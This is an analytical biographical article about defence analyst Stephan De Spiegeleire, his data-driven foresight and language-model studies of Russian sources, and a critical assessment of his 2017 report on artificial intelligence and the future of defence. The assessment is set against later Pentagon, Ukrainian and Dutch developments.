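# Stephan De Spiegeleire on artificial intelligence and the future of defence

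## De Spiegeleire's career, his foresight methods and the 2017 report

Stephan De Spiegeleire is a defence analyst at The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS), a Dutch research institute. In the 2017 report *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Defense*, he and his colleagues Matthijs Maas and Tim Sweijs argued that artificial intelligence (AI) may change what an armed force is and does. Most writers on military AI at the time asked how it would improve the forces that states already have. The three also advised smaller states such as the Netherlands on how to prepare.

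De Spiegeleire began as a Soviet specialist. He studied Slavic philology at KU Leuven in Belgium, took master's degrees in Geneva and at Columbia University, and then did doctoral work in political science at the University of California, Los Angeles, where he received a C.Phil., a degree for candidates who have passed their examinations but not finished a dissertation. He spent nearly ten years at RAND, the American policy research corporation, interrupted by periods at the Stiftung Wissenschaft und Politik in Germany and the Western European Union's Institute for Security Studies in Paris. Since the mid-2000s he has worked in the Netherlands, at HCSS and at TNO, the Dutch organisation for applied research. His main subject became how defence ministries plan for a future they cannot predict, though he continued to study Russia.

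The published biographies disagree on the dates of De Spiegeleire's career. European Forum Alpbach's *Stephan De Spiegeleire*, a year-by-year CV, places him at RAND from 1989 to 1993, in Germany until 1996, in Paris until 1999, at RAND again until 2005 and at the Dutch institutes from then on. Kyiv Security Forum's *Stephan De Spiegeleire* places him at RAND continuously from 1989 to 1999, which omits Germany and France and is probably a mistake. James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Stephan De Spiegeleire* starts the Dutch period in 2004 and gives his last RAND post as Director for Defense and Security at RAND Europe, where the Alpbach CV has "Deputy Programme Director". HCSS's *Stephan De Spiegeleire*, a staff profile still online in September 2026, gives his present post as Principal Scientist. That profile is weak evidence by itself, since its wording nearly matches FREE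 Network's *Stephan De Spiegeleire*, a biography last updated in February 2020, but Willemsen (2025), in *HCSS Annual Report 2025*, also lists him among the staff in December 2025.

### Event data and the Strategic Monitor

In defence planning, foresight is the structured study of possible futures, so that a ministry can prepare for several of them. The Kyiv Security Forum calls De Spiegeleire a "father" of the Dutch National Security Strategy of 2007, which begins with foresight, followed by a national risk assessment and then capabilities-based planning (deciding what the state must be able to do before deciding what to buy). In the following decade he tried to base foresight on more data.

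He applied his foresight methods mainly in the Strategic Monitor, a programme in which the Dutch government pays research institutes to track its security environment. The work drew on event data, which are machine-readable records of who did what to whom on which day. Software extracts these records from far more news reports than any team of analysts could read.

De Spiegeleire (2016), in *Great Power Assertivitis*, used such data to ask whether the great powers were becoming more assertive. He counted a country as more assertive when it increased the power it projects in fact or professes in words. He compared the event data for China, Europe, India, Russia and the United States with slower indicators such as arms sales, military spending, troop deployments and stocks of weapons. The two kinds of evidence disagreed. In the event data, negative military action, which he presumed to be the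 most dangerous form of assertiveness, had risen noticeably over the past few years. But arms sales had fallen, spending had levelled off, and the great powers' deployed troops had dropped from 330,000 in 2012 to 280,000 in 2013, recovering only to 285,000 in 2014. The powers had more tanks and attack helicopters, but fewer bombers and frigates.

It was sensible to compare the two, because more press coverage of a region can raise a count of events taken from the news but not a count of frigates. De Spiegeleire concluded that the evidence did not show the general spike that pundits assumed, but he singled out China and Russia as clear cases of what he called "assertivitis", an almost pathological urge to assert one's power. He admitted that it looks pathological from a Western European point of view.

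The data recorded which great powers were being assertive and how strongly, but not why, so De Spiegeleire turned to research on bullying in schools for policy advice. He drew from it suggestions such as neutral monitoring by a group of smaller countries and an early, "light" form of crisis management. He presented these as best efforts to experiment with, and conceded that a school has authority over a bully that no one has over a great power. HCSS's *Taking Russian Assertiveness Seriously* (2020) draws much the same advice from the same research, with the modelling of what drives assertiveness still to come. At this stage, the method measured great-power behaviour but did not yet explain or predict it.

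The Monitor continued to combine automated counts with human reading. HCSS's *Conflict and Cooperation*, written for the 2016–2017 edition, used two large event datasets, GDELT and ICEWS, to track trends. According to Clingendael's *Analyzing the Future*, the 2018–2019 edition also included horizon scanning, in which people monitored hundreds of foresight sources by hand, coded the signals they found and passed them to experts for assessment.

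### RuBase and the 2025 study of Russian sources

In the RuBase project (short for a knowledge base on Russia), De Spiegeleire applied these newer tools to his first subject. HCSS says it was needed because Western knowledge of Russia had withered after the Cold War, just as the country was turning confrontational again. De Spiegeleire led the project jointly with Adam Stulberg of Georgia Tech. The team gathered texts through search queries and added event datasets, surveys of elite opinion, and economic and military figures. They then explored the material by reading it and by using supervised and unsupervised machine learning. In supervised learning, the program learns from examples that people have labelled. In unsupervised learning, it looks for groupings by itself.

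A later RuBase study, which HCSS carried out under a framework agreement with the Royal Netherlands Army, shows the method most clearly. In *A Militarily Regenerated Russia as a Future Threat to NATO*, De Spiegeleire and Pavlenko (2025) examined how Russians discuss whether their army can rebuild after its losses in Ukraine and what Russia intends towards NATO. They used more than 197,000 Russian-language documents, including primary sources, posts by military bloggers, military periodicals, newspapers, academic work and podcasts.

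Human experts and several large language models then worked together over repeated rounds to develop categories for this material, starting from earlier RuBase work. For military recovery, the headings included manpower, industry, logistics, doctrine, technology and support in society. The larger NATO scheme covered military, political, economic, informational and technological signs, and marked the intent behind each as benign, malign or ambiguous. The analysts then used language models from Meta, OpenAI and Google to classify the documents' contents, analyse the results and help write the report. The models appear by name in the author line.

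Russian sources gave mixed evidence of military recovery. They described reforms to the training of non-commissioned officers that drew on lessons from the war, and the return of stored T-62 tanks to service. They also described volunteers filling gaps in vehicle transport and crews stripping equipment for spare parts, which suggests that formal logistics were struggling. The sources discussed 10 to 15 new divisions along the western borders and arms production well beyond what the war in Ukraine required. They frequently framed both as defence against NATO's expansion, and De Spiegeleire and Pavlenko acknowledge that it is hard to separate a defensive reaction from offensive preparation.

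Language models judged the accuracy of the output, and people did a limited review of small samples. De Spiegeleire and Pavlenko call these checks insufficient for definitive policy conclusions, and they give no error rate in their executive summary. They rate the method at level 3 to 4 on the nine-level scale of technology readiness, meaning the parts work together but nobody has tested them in the field. In a note added after the text was final, they report substantial progress on a fuller evaluation.

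The study has a weakness beyond sample size. Language models helped to draw up the categories, assign material to them, judge the assignments and write up the results, so a misreading that the models share could pass through every stage, with only the small human samples to catch it. De Spiegeleire and Pavlenko also claim better recall than traditional analysis because their corpus is so large. But recall is the share of the relevant material that a search finds, and a larger corpus does not establish that this share is higher. They say that the validation cannot support policy conclusions, but then write that Russia's "demonstrated" ability to regenerate shows the need for European states to transform their defence institutions. That may well be true, but this study does not demonstrate it.

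The approach has since spread among his colleagues. HCSS's *GENOME* (2026) presents a new event dataset that Alessandro Dell'Orto and Jesse Kommandeur built with language models. De Spiegeleire is not an author, but HCSS's *Russia Knowledge Database* lists him and Kommandeur as the RuBase team.

### The 2017 report

The 2017 report, HCSS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Defense*, differs from these data studies. De Spiegeleire and colleagues call it a think-piece. They relied on published overviews for the technology, and their primer on AI draws heavily on the standard textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig and on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. The report then presents their own framework for thinking about defence and twelve illustrative uses of AI, and ends with recommendations.

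The central idea also predates De Spiegeleire's interest in AI. In July 2013 he presented HCSS's *The Birth of a New Form of ‘Armed Force’* (2013) in a talk at RAND in Washington. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies also lists a 2016 publication of his on the "defense and security ecosystem", which became the outermost of the report's four layers of defence. The report seems to be an existing argument about defence, with AI as a powerful new example.

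The Dutch Ministry of Defence funded the report through its support for the HCSS War Studies Program. The authors state that the views are theirs alone. Parts of the report were probably unflattering to the ministry, such as the expectation that software will take over much of its civil servants' work, including policy analysis. De Spiegeleire later applied that forecast to his own field in his work with language models. The authors do, however, end their summary by praising Dutch defence for already moving in the direction they recommend.

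The authors write that they are not technical AI specialists, and also not military professionals, defence planners or acquisition practitioners. The second disclaimer seems at odds with De Spiegeleire's career. Defence and security planning is his main research area according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, and the European Forum Alpbach lists a 2010 paper of his in the ministry's own Future Policy Survey. A charitable reading is that he studies and advises planners but is not an official who draws up force plans, which is a real distinction. The authors present their distance from defence as a partial advantage because it leaves them freer to question what armed force is for, but De Spiegeleire, at least, was not so distant. They knew the defence field well, while their treatment of AI relies on careful reading.

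### Intelligence and the three levels of AI

Much of the report depends on how it defines intelligence. De Spiegeleire and colleagues start from the work of the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who surveyed more than 70 definitions and reduced them to an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They prefer a shorter definition from Stanford University's Formal Reasoning Group, "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world".

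The word "computational" limits the definition to taking in information and working out what to do. It excludes muscle, armour and money, which also help an agent to get what it wants. The definition does not mention a brain or awareness, so the authors can apply it to people, animals and machines. It also fits organisations. A general staff that collects reports, compares courses of action and issues orders is computing in this sense, and the authors describe clans, cities and states as more or less intelligent. In their account of history, the groups that were cleverer at using new technologies and new ways of organising people typically prevailed.

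This last step needs more care than the definition can provide, because a ministry has many conflicting goals, while a person or a chess program has fairly clear ones. The argument also risks being circular. If the main sign that a group was intelligent is that it won, we learn very little from the claim that "the more intelligent groups won". Making that a real claim would require a way to measure a group's intelligence before the contest, which the formula does not provide.

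Textbooks distinguish AI systems that think from those that act, and systems that copy humans from those that aim at ideal rationality. The 2017 report focuses on systems that act rationally, because armed forces care more about what a machine can do than about its inner workings, and because the advantage lies in surpassing people rather than resembling them.

The authors then sort AI into three levels, which they also treat as successive generations:

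- Narrow AI equals or exceeds human intelligence at specific tasks. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, is one of their examples. Others are Google's Go program AlphaGo, spam filters and the guidance systems of anti-missile guns.
- General AI matches the full range of human performance across any task.
- Superintelligence exceeds human intelligence across any task.

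The levels bring back breadth, which the Stanford formula had dropped. Legg and Hutter made breadth part of intelligence itself, with their "wide range of environments", and Deep Blue scores poorly by that standard. Under the shorter Stanford formula, a machine with a single goal can count as intelligent, and breadth separates narrow from general AI.

Narrow AI, such as a spam filter, does one specific task, while general AI can do everything a person can. In 2017 it was easy to imagine a jump from one to the other, but the language models in De Spiegeleire's 2025 study fit neither description. Models of this general-purpose kind helped to devise categories, sort Russian documents, grade the sorting and draft the text, which is far more than one specific task. Yet De Spiegeleire and Pavlenko would not base a policy conclusion on the output without much more checking.

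## Why AI may change what armed force is

Armed forces in 2017 looked much as they had for a century, with uniformed soldiers serving in a hierarchy, using tanks, frigates and jets, and taking orders from a national government. De Spiegeleire and colleagues found that nearly all writing on military AI took this picture for granted. One example is a 2016 study of autonomy by the Defense Science Board, a committee of civilian experts that advises the Pentagon. The board listed the conditions in which autonomous systems help most, such as very fast decisions, large volumes of mixed data and unreliable communications. These conditions can arise in preventing a war as much as in fighting one, but the board applied its list almost entirely to operations against an enemy. De Spiegeleire and colleagues suspect that such work misses the larger effect of AI. They call this a hunch and support it with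 arguments that range from human evolution to Airbnb.

### From early humans to the industrial army

Humans are a weak species, with no armour, claws or venom, and their young stay helpless for longer than those of any other known animal. They still came to dominate every stronger animal. De Spiegeleire and colleagues credit intelligence, which people used to make weapons and to cooperate with strangers as well as kin. The authors think cooperation mattered more. They rely on the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who counts about 200 genera of large land mammals some 70,000 years ago and only about 100 when farming began. Harari attributes this loss to humans, who did not yet have the wheel, writing or iron tools. The Neanderthals, who were stronger than *Homo sapiens* and had larger brains, disappeared too.

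This evidence supports less than De Spiegeleire and his co-authors want. The hunters who cooperated also carried spears, so we cannot separate the effect of cooperation from that of the tools. An advantage over other species also tells us little about wars between states, because both sides are human and can cooperate. The authors accept part of this, writing that human groups built ever more destructive weapons, up to the nuclear bomb, while also getting better at propaganda, logistics and command. A more modest claim seems right, namely that armed force has always included organisation and persuasion as well as weapons.

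De Spiegeleire and colleagues argue that the new ways of organising people around machines in the industrial revolution had a greater effect than the machines themselves, although schoolbooks explain the period by inventions such as the steam engine and the cotton gin. People invented the division of labour, the modern firm, the nation state and its ministries, and then kept adjusting them, much as engineers kept adjusting engines. De Spiegeleire and colleagues call these inventions social technologies and include the modern armed forces among them. Before the Treaties of Westphalia in 1648, a conventional starting date for the system of states, tribes, clans and religious groups also wielded armed force. They also cite the origin of the word "arm", which probably goes back to an ancient root meaning "to fit together", and conclude that an armed force is whatever people fit together to impose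 their will.

It is useful to remember that people invented the defence ministry, but we can't infer from this that it will soon change. Writing is also an invention, and it has lasted for thousands of years. De Spiegeleire and his co-authors also cite historical research that found violence fell greatly once states monopolised force, which is a good reason to keep defence ministries.

They draw their reason for expecting change now from business. In the book *Platform Revolution*, Geoffrey Parker, Marshall Van Alstyne and Sangeet Paul Choudary describe companies that create value by connecting outsiders. A traditional firm develops a product itself and controls its suppliers. A platform such as Airbnb or Uber lets other people supply the rooms or the cars and profits from the exchange. Most of these partners come to the platform rather than being chosen by it. AI makes such firms more powerful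 because their programs learn from the data these exchanges produce.

De Spiegeleire and colleagues ask whether it is wise to assume that defence is immune to such change. If defence is not immune, a ministry could produce some of its security by helping citizens, firms and programmers to act. AI might then affect defence most through something other than weapons.

### Is defence ready for a platform?

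*Platform Revolution* lists four traits that make an industry vulnerable to this kind of disruption. In footnote 207, De Spiegeleire and colleagues explain why defence may seem to lack all four, then respond to that objection.

| Trait of a vulnerable industry | Why defence may seem to lack it | The authors' reply |
|---|---|---|
| It depends heavily on information | Defence is physical | Defence is becoming more informational |
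| Its gatekeepers cannot easily scale up | States guard the gate through their monopoly on legitimate violence | National armed forces scale poorly and find the gate harder to hold |
| It is highly fragmented | A few arms firms sell to a few governments | Many potential providers of security exist, with poor connections between them |
| Some parties know far more than others | Secrecy maintains this gap, and should | The gap is closing |

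They add that the objection reflects an industrial-age idea of defence, and that people in the car business once thought Detroit was safe from Silicon Valley.

The reply about information is the best of the four, since armies do spend more and more of their effort collecting and sorting data. The reply about fragmentation doesn't address the objection, which is about who makes weapons. The authors point instead to people who might contribute to security in some wider sense, such as app developers, but a country can have thousands of them and still buy all its artillery shells from two firms.

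The reply about secrecy weakens their argument. A platform profits by closing a wide gap in knowledge, so if that gap is already closing in defence, defence fits the trait less well every year. They also skip half of the objection, that some secrecy is desirable. A ministry that opened its war plans to outside contributors would also reveal them to the enemy.

Travellers who prefer a stranger's flat to a hotel can book one, but nobody can lawfully hire a stranger to carry out an air strike. Militias and hackers get around the state's monopoly on force, but most citizens probably want the state to keep it. Detroit is also an awkward example, because Uber changed who drives and who gets paid but didn't remove the need for carmakers.

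The analogy therefore works for the parts of defence that handle information, but works badly for those that deliver explosives or need secrecy. De Spiegeleire and his co-authors could accept this limit, because they still see a need for soldiers who intervene heavily, physically and late. But it means the platform would add to the armed forces, and there is little reason to expect it to replace them.

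### The four layers of defence

To show where AI could have effects outside weapons, De Spiegeleire and colleagues divide defence into four layers and draw them as concentric circles.

The armed forces, meaning the people who fight and their equipment, are at the centre. AI's uses here are finding targets, planning missions and steering weapons. A pilot who identifies a ground target by eye, for example, has to fly dangerously close to it. Radar works from further away but gives too many false alarms, so DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has funded software that recognises targets in radar data.

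The defence organisation, meaning the ministry and the support services, recruits, buys, budgets and keeps records so that others can fight. Engineers wrote most of its software by hand, in millions of lines of code that were often faulty and expensive to fix. De Spiegeleire and his co-authors expect programs that learn from data to take over gradually, with recruitment, procurement, budgeting and personnel management among the easy early uses.

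The whole of government also includes every other public body with some responsibility for security. The Netherlands has tried this broader approach on foreign missions, counter-terrorism and water security, though De Spiegeleire and his co-authors call the general trend "glacially slow". Two departments can write contradictory policies without knowing it, and software that reads both departments' papers could reveal the conflict. The authors are less hopeful about politicians, who may ignore even excellent evidence of what works.

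The defence and security ecosystem covers everyone outside government who could help, including sympathisers abroad. In quiet times it is mostly invisible. The authors think of its members as sensors, who notice what is happening, and effectors, who act on it. Farmers, fishermen and mothers with smartphones could help stabilise an unstable region, and app developers could build tools against propaganda. A cabinet cannot give these people orders, as it can in principle with its ministries. In the authors' plan, the defence organisation would encourage and connect them, and use AI to help it see early where trouble was starting.

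AI could also change whom defence deals with. For most of the industrial age, the authors write, defence meant one armed force against another. More recently it has meant whole governments, or even whole societies, against each other. They wonder whether defence will next deal directly with individuals. They borrow the idea from Ginni Rometty, then chief executive of IBM, who wanted companies to use AI to know people as individuals rather than only as customers. A defence ministry might similarly bypass institutions and learn what moves a particular person towards or away from violence. Google's Jigsaw unit had already tried something like this by placing advertisements for videos critical of ISIS beside the searches of possible recruits.

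De Spiegeleire and his co-authors write that the state should foster each person's flourishing, but in the same sentence they call that person the "primary target of our purposive actions". These two ideas are in tension. They also ask whether the Russian leadership's techniques for influencing behaviour, which it uses mainly on its own population, are a more cost-effective approach to defence. They may be, but a democracy would want firm limits on such methods before adopting them.

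### Office AI in the Pentagon

The prediction about ministries is the easiest to check, because the United States has since given its defence staff wide access to AI. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a portal to commercial language models, to service members, civilian staff and contractors. Harper (2026) reports in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’* that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used it by September 2026. About 500,000 of them seemed to use it nearly every day. A senior official compared this with roughly 80,000 users of generative AI at the start of the second Trump administration. Staff had also built 100,000 agents, programs that carry out tasks with some independence. Hale (2026) describes in *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* how staff now use the portal to help produce reports to the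 legislature, the sort of paperwork that De Spiegeleire and colleagues had in mind.

The counts are unreliable. One day after Harper's article, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported a one-week figure from the Pentagon's top AI officer that was higher than Harper's all-time total. The two officials were probably counting different things.

More seriously, none of these numbers measures the work itself. British civilian ministries have come closer. The UK Government reported that civil servants in a cross-government trial of tools such as Microsoft 365 Copilot saved an average of 26 minutes a day. But the Department for Business and Trade ran its own Copilot trial with 1,000 staff, and according to Civil Service World's *Copilot* (2025), they saved the most time on written work, some other tasks took longer with the tool, and the evaluators found no evidence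 that the saved time had raised productivity. The Pentagon's figures don't show whether a defence ministry would do better or worse.

De Spiegeleire and colleagues were right that AI from the civilian market would move into defence offices. The portal offers Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok, and the "homebrew" military models that came before it had far fewer users. They also expected efficiency gains to make the change irresistible, but mass use in the Pentagon came before anyone had published such gains. They did not stress the computing capacity that mass use requires. The department's chief AI officer told the conference that Harper covered that there is not enough capacity to put AI into everything.

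### Ukraine since 2022

Ukraine is a harder test. Polischuk, a Ukrainian, proposed a defence ecosystem for the country in *Ecosystem Platform for the Defence and Security Sector of Ukraine* (2020), two years before the full-scale invasion, citing the 2017 report for its four layers. He complained that Ukrainian agencies duplicated effort by each trying to build a full set of capabilities, and that the whole sector was still closed to society in the Soviet manner. His figures are a better argument against defence secrecy than anything in footnote 207. By his account, about 55 per cent of defence procurement spending went through closed procedures, and independent experts put corruption in those purchases at 5 to 40 per cent.

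Polischuk wanted open information platforms to link the state's agencies with industry and citizens' organisations, with a clear role for each and fiscal incentives for private investors. He also wanted a single strategic centre to guide this ecosystem, although he lists the absence of a central controller among the features of a complex system. De Spiegeleire and colleagues, by contrast, say that a ministry should not try to command its ecosystem. AI is almost absent from Polischuk's plan, which gives more space to blockchain. He may have been in a position to act on the plan, since Firstpost reports that an Oleksandr Polishchuk, probably the same man, was deputy defence minister from October 2019 to July 2023.

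Polischuk predicted that high-tech, adaptable armies would defeat armies that rely on mass. Some of what happened after 2022 looks like an ecosystem at work. Ukrainians have used a phone app, ePPO, to report incoming drones and missiles, and a government chatbot to report Russian troops. Volunteers have built drones and raised the money for them, and units share a picture of the battlefield through software called Delta.

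In an August 2026 speech published by the Dutch government, the State Secretary for Defence described a visit to Major Robert Brovdi, who was a businessman until 2022 and now commands Ukraine's drone forces. In his command post, AI systems process live drone video, pick out possible targets and calculate the chance of success. Every mission adds data on which drone and software version performed best. In a January 2025 discussion transcribed by NATO, the alliance's head, Mark Rutte, said that Ukraine has to bring in new technology every two weeks, while NATO's bureaucracies, built around tanks and jets, slow its use of AI.

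AI and civilian talent have gone into the innermost layer of defence and made it deadlier, which is a problem for the 2017 report. Brovdi's command estimated that it spent an average of 969 dollars to kill one Russian soldier, while Russia spent about 58,000 dollars to recruit, train, equip and deploy him. The command calculated these figures itself, and it is unclear what the lower one leaves out. Whatever the true figures, a drone that carries explosives to a soldier is industrial-kinetic force, no matter who built it or how advanced its software is.

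Mass still matters. Russian minefields did much to stop Ukraine's counter-offensive in 2023, and both armies have fired millions of artillery shells. Rutte praised Ukrainian drones that cost 400 dollars and destroy tanks worth millions, but he complained that NATO's defence industry does not produce enough. He also said that Russia copies Ukrainian technology within two weeks. A clever design therefore gives only a short lead, and an army needs large numbers to exploit it. Cheap technology in large quantities has worked well in this war, although Polischuk contrasted high technology with mass.

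The State Secretary described one new development, in which Ukrainian troops retook a position earlier in 2026 using only ground robots and drones. That changes who has to be in the trench, but the aim of retaking a position was already common in 1916.

Ukraine's single platform may also be unfinished. Another Ukrainian article, *Forming a digital national security ecosystem to counter hybrid threats*, argues that the country's experience since 2014 shows it critically needs one, and proposes a five-part conceptual model.

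De Spiegeleire and colleagues wrote that an ecosystem stays hidden in safe times and appears when a threat grows, which fits Ukraine well. But they expected it to help most with prevention and resilience. The war provides some evidence about resilience but none that an ecosystem can prevent a war, because Ukraine's became visible mostly after the invasion began.

### Civilians as sensors and health data as intelligence

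Ukraine's apps also raise a legal problem. The law of armed conflict protects civilians from attack, but they lose that protection for as long as they take a direct part in hostilities. Someone who sends the position of a tank to a gun crew may be doing that. It depends partly on how directly the message leads to an attack, and lawyers disagree about what counts. Someone who warns the neighbours about a missile is much less likely to lose protection. An app can blur the difference, because its users may not know what the army does with their reports. People who have never used the app are also at risk, since soldiers may treat anyone with a phone as a spotter.

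De Spiegeleire and colleagues want a dialogue about the legal and ethical aspects of AI, but the farmers, fishermen and mothers in their example live in fragile or violent regions, where an armed group may not care about the law. A state could reduce the risk by keeping warning apps separate from targeting apps and telling people which one they had. It would then get less military use out of its citizens, but that seems acceptable.

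The second worry is privacy. The authors expect medicine to become more predictive and personal, with sensors and algorithms that track people's health closely. They suggest that the same sensors, data and algorithms might be "equally useful for defense and security purposes". They concede that this would need society's approval and an open discussion of privacy. But patients share such data to get well, and few would expect a ministry to use it to judge whether they are dangerous. European data protection law restricts the reuse of personal data for purposes incompatible with the original one, but it largely excludes national security, so it may not protect these patients.

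The report describes methods that let software compute on encrypted records without revealing them. These methods would solve only part of the privacy problem, because a system meant to steer individuals away from violence must eventually identify them.

Such a system would often flag the wrong person. Suppose 100 people in a population of one million will turn violent, and the system catches 99 of them but wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else. It would flag about 10,000 harmless people, and only about one in a hundred people on its list would turn violent. Real systems would probably do worse, because violence is harder to predict than this example assumes. Patients who knew about such a list might also tell their doctors less, which would make the data worse for medicine too.

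## What small and medium-sized states should do about military AI

De Spiegeleire and colleagues wrote for states such as the Netherlands, which have capable armed forces but cannot match a great power's spending. They organised their advice in a grid, with the four layers of defence on one axis and the three levels of AI on the other.

| Layer of defence | Narrow AI | General AI | Superintelligence |
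|---|---|---|---|
| Armed forces | Monitor frontrunners and acquire opportunistically | Review whether the current force structure is robust | No separate entry |
| Ministry of defence | Identify short-term challenges and opportunities | Identify long-term challenges and opportunities | No separate entry |
| Whole of government | Identify short-term challenges and opportunities | Identify long-term challenges and opportunities | Catalyse dialogue with all stakeholders |
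| Defence and security ecosystem | Explore new niches | Explore new niches | Existential challenges and opportunities: a fundamental rethink of defence |

*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Defense* argues that small states should shift their attention and money away from weapons and towards society and more advanced AI. An arrow pointing down and to the right across the grid shows this shift.

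Some cells in the grid contain very little. The advice in a ministry's own row, for example, is to identify challenges and opportunities, which the ministry presumably already knew to do. The text around the grid is more helpful.

The top-left cell covers narrow AI in the armed forces. Its advice to "monitor frontrunners and acquire opportunistically" means watching what the United States and other leaders develop, then buying what proves useful. The small state would benefit from research the frontrunners had paid for, as the authors say their own country's defence industry had done in many large procurement projects. It could still spend some of its own research money on a promising opportunity. For general AI, the armed forces should review whether their present structure is robust, but the authors do not explain how.

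The authors expect a more normal market in the two middle rows, because ministries can use much the same software as other large organisations. They admit that defence organisations often mismanage ordinary software too, and mention the "debacle" of introducing the business system SAP. For the whole of government, they suggest that software might reveal hidden policy conflicts, and give European farm protection as an example. They ask whether the officials who shield farmers from imports know how this affects young people in North Africa, and so Europe's security.

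The niches in the bottom row include detecting conflicts early and calming a society when a politician tries to whip up sectarian hatred. The authors also recommend close relationships with companies such as Google, Facebook, IBM and Microsoft. They think a defence organisation would probably achieve more through such a relationship than through anything defence organisations were then pursuing.

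### The value-for-money argument

The case for this advice is mainly financial and starts from the fact that great powers will outspend everyone else on AI weapons. De Spiegeleire and colleagues cite a Pentagon plan to request $12 billion to $15 billion in its 2017 budget for war games and demonstrations of new technology, including autonomous weapons. American spending on unmanned aircraft had already risen from $283 million in 2000 to $2.9 billion in 2016.

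Costs in this market also rise fast. The authors cite economists' work on defence inflation and a 1979 joke by Norman Augustine, an American aerospace executive. He predicted that by 2054 the entire US defence budget would buy only one aircraft, which the Air Force and the Navy would have to share.

Secrecy and a small number of suppliers push prices up further and make each purchase more political. SWP, the German institute where De Spiegeleire worked in the 1990s, similarly describes an arms market with strict confidentiality, small production runs and export restrictions.

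De Spiegeleire and his co-authors therefore conclude that a small state should let its allies pay for the research and buy the results later. The American product will be expensive, but probably better value than anything the small state could develop itself. The state can then put its own effort into prevention, resilience and civilian technology. They write that a small country cannot build a sixth-generation fighter, but it can apply existing open-source software to the early signs of a conflict.

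They never compare the price of an AI weapon with that of a prevention programme, or estimate how much security each would provide. "Superior value for money" is their judgement, and they often word it as a suspicion.

The claim about rising costs is the weakest step in the argument. Augustine's joke is about crewed aircraft, but the AI that has mattered most in Ukraine works with drones that can cost a few hundred dollars. A small state does not have to wait for the Pentagon to develop such drones. The point about secrecy and few suppliers also counts against buying later, because a state that waits still has to buy from the same few firms.

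The authors also expected government money to keep shifting away from defence. The opposite has happened in the Netherlands, where the governing coalition has agreed to fix defence spending in law at 3.5 per cent of GDP towards 2035, according to the Ministerie van Defensie's *Defensienota 2026* (2026), the letter presenting the government's defence white paper. With more money, the ministry can afford more than one of the options in the grid, though it still has to choose among them.

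### Targeting or conflict prevention?

The 2017 report contains twelve use cases for AI:

- cyber operations
- algorithmic targeting
- handing a mission over to the next unit
- situational awareness
- planning and allocating manpower
- analysing targets and audiences
- learning lessons from operations
- comparing options for new equipment
- medical records and medical evacuation
- classifying and sharing secret documents
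- conflict prevention
- societal resilience

Eight of the twelve cases, from targeting to medical records, are labelled "A2A", meaning armed force against armed force. This is odd, because De Spiegeleire and colleagues say the best value lies elsewhere. They explain that the list reflects the existing literature, and they use the label loosely. Only three of the eight have no other label, and A2A covers software that ranks a patient's health problems. But the two cases they consider most important come last, and the one on resilience does not describe any working system.

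Suppose a state can fund either algorithmic targeting or conflict prevention, but not both. Targeting software recognises objects from a safe distance and helps commanders decide what to strike. It has to cope with decoys and learn from few examples. It might also prevent mistakes. An analyst whom the authors quote suggests that a computer could check an aid organisation's database and find that a building is a hospital, which a commander might not know. An army can test much of this before it buys, by counting the targets the software finds and the false alarms it raises.

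For prevention, De Spiegeleire and his co-authors rely on the Redirect Method, an advertising project that Google's Jigsaw unit aimed at possible ISIS recruits. In a pilot of about two months, it drew more than 300,000 people to anti-ISIS videos. Searchers clicked on the advertisements three or four times as often as in a typical campaign. The project used existing videos and did not try to identify anyone, so it avoided putting harmless people on a list.

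These figures count clicks and views, so they don't show how many viewers would have joined ISIS or how many changed their minds. The authors concede that the project got some potential fighters "to at least look" at the videos, but they also call it arguably more effective than what defence organisations had achieved, a comparison the pilot cannot support.

By the authors' reasoning, the state should fund prevention now and buy targeting software from an ally later. This makes sense for a state mainly worried about terrorism. A pilot like Jigsaw's is probably cheap, and little is lost if it fails. It also needs knowledge of local languages and grievances that an ally may not have. But a state that fears a Russian attack within a few years should choose targeting software. The ability to destroy armoured divisions may deter such an attack, which advertisements will not stop. The authors look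 for prevention mostly outside the armed forces and give too little weight to deterrence, which is also a form of prevention.

### The seven recommendations

De Spiegeleire and colleagues end with seven recommendations to small and medium-sized defence organisations:

1. Think about AI from the security goals they want to reach, and not from their present structures.
2. Draw up a prioritised list of AI applications that they can introduce quickly, preferably with an "agent of change" to start the work.
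3. Open a dialogue across the ecosystem about opportunities and about legal, ethical and privacy problems.
4. Design a portfolio of capabilities, partnerships and policies that concentrates on the lower rows of the grid.
5. Keep up with the field by involving the whole ecosystem, beyond the "golden triangle" of government, industry and research institutes.
6. Give new options without powerful supporters a fair chance against expensive existing programmes.
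7. Start thinking about superintelligence.

The second recommendation is the easiest to check, because it only requires finding out whether a ministry has such a list and someone in charge of it. The fourth could be checked if a ministry published its AI spending by layer. An outsider could also find out whether the dialogue in the third took place, though a single conference might satisfy it. The others describe attitudes more than actions, and none of the seven has a deadline, a budget or a measure of success.

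### Dutch policy in 2025 and 2026

Dutch defence has a data science and AI strategy for 2023–2027, a digital transformation strategy from 2025 and an industrial strategy for 2025–2029, according to a letter published by the Tweede Kamer (2025), the lower house of parliament. In the letter introducing the digital strategy, the Ministerie van Defensie (2025), the Dutch defence ministry, wrote that it must turn digitalisation into combat power more effectively than the adversary does. The ministry's note on the 2026 white paper describes a force that puts combat power, endurance and adaptability ahead of efficiency and mixes high-end systems with "affordable mass".

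The drone programme departs furthest from the advice to wait and buy. In a July 2026 letter, the Ministerie van Defensie (2026) announced a five-year programme, with a budget of just over 150 million euros for 2027–2031, in which Dutch companies will develop and produce long-range weapons for the Dutch forces. A new army unit will test and use the weapons. The ministry also chose a Dutch firm, Intelic, as its partner for battlefield drone software, to keep the knowledge in the country.

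The ministry has also changed how it buys drones. It now asks industry for an operational effect instead of a specified product, and works with the chosen companies for years to keep improving the result. It has set aside 1.1 billion euros for strategic cooperation with industry, and is using part of this to fund two development contests worth 15 and 30 million. This resembles the sixth recommendation, since it gives small firms a way into a system that favours large programmes. But the money goes to weapons, which are in the row that De Spiegeleire and colleagues wanted to move attention away from.

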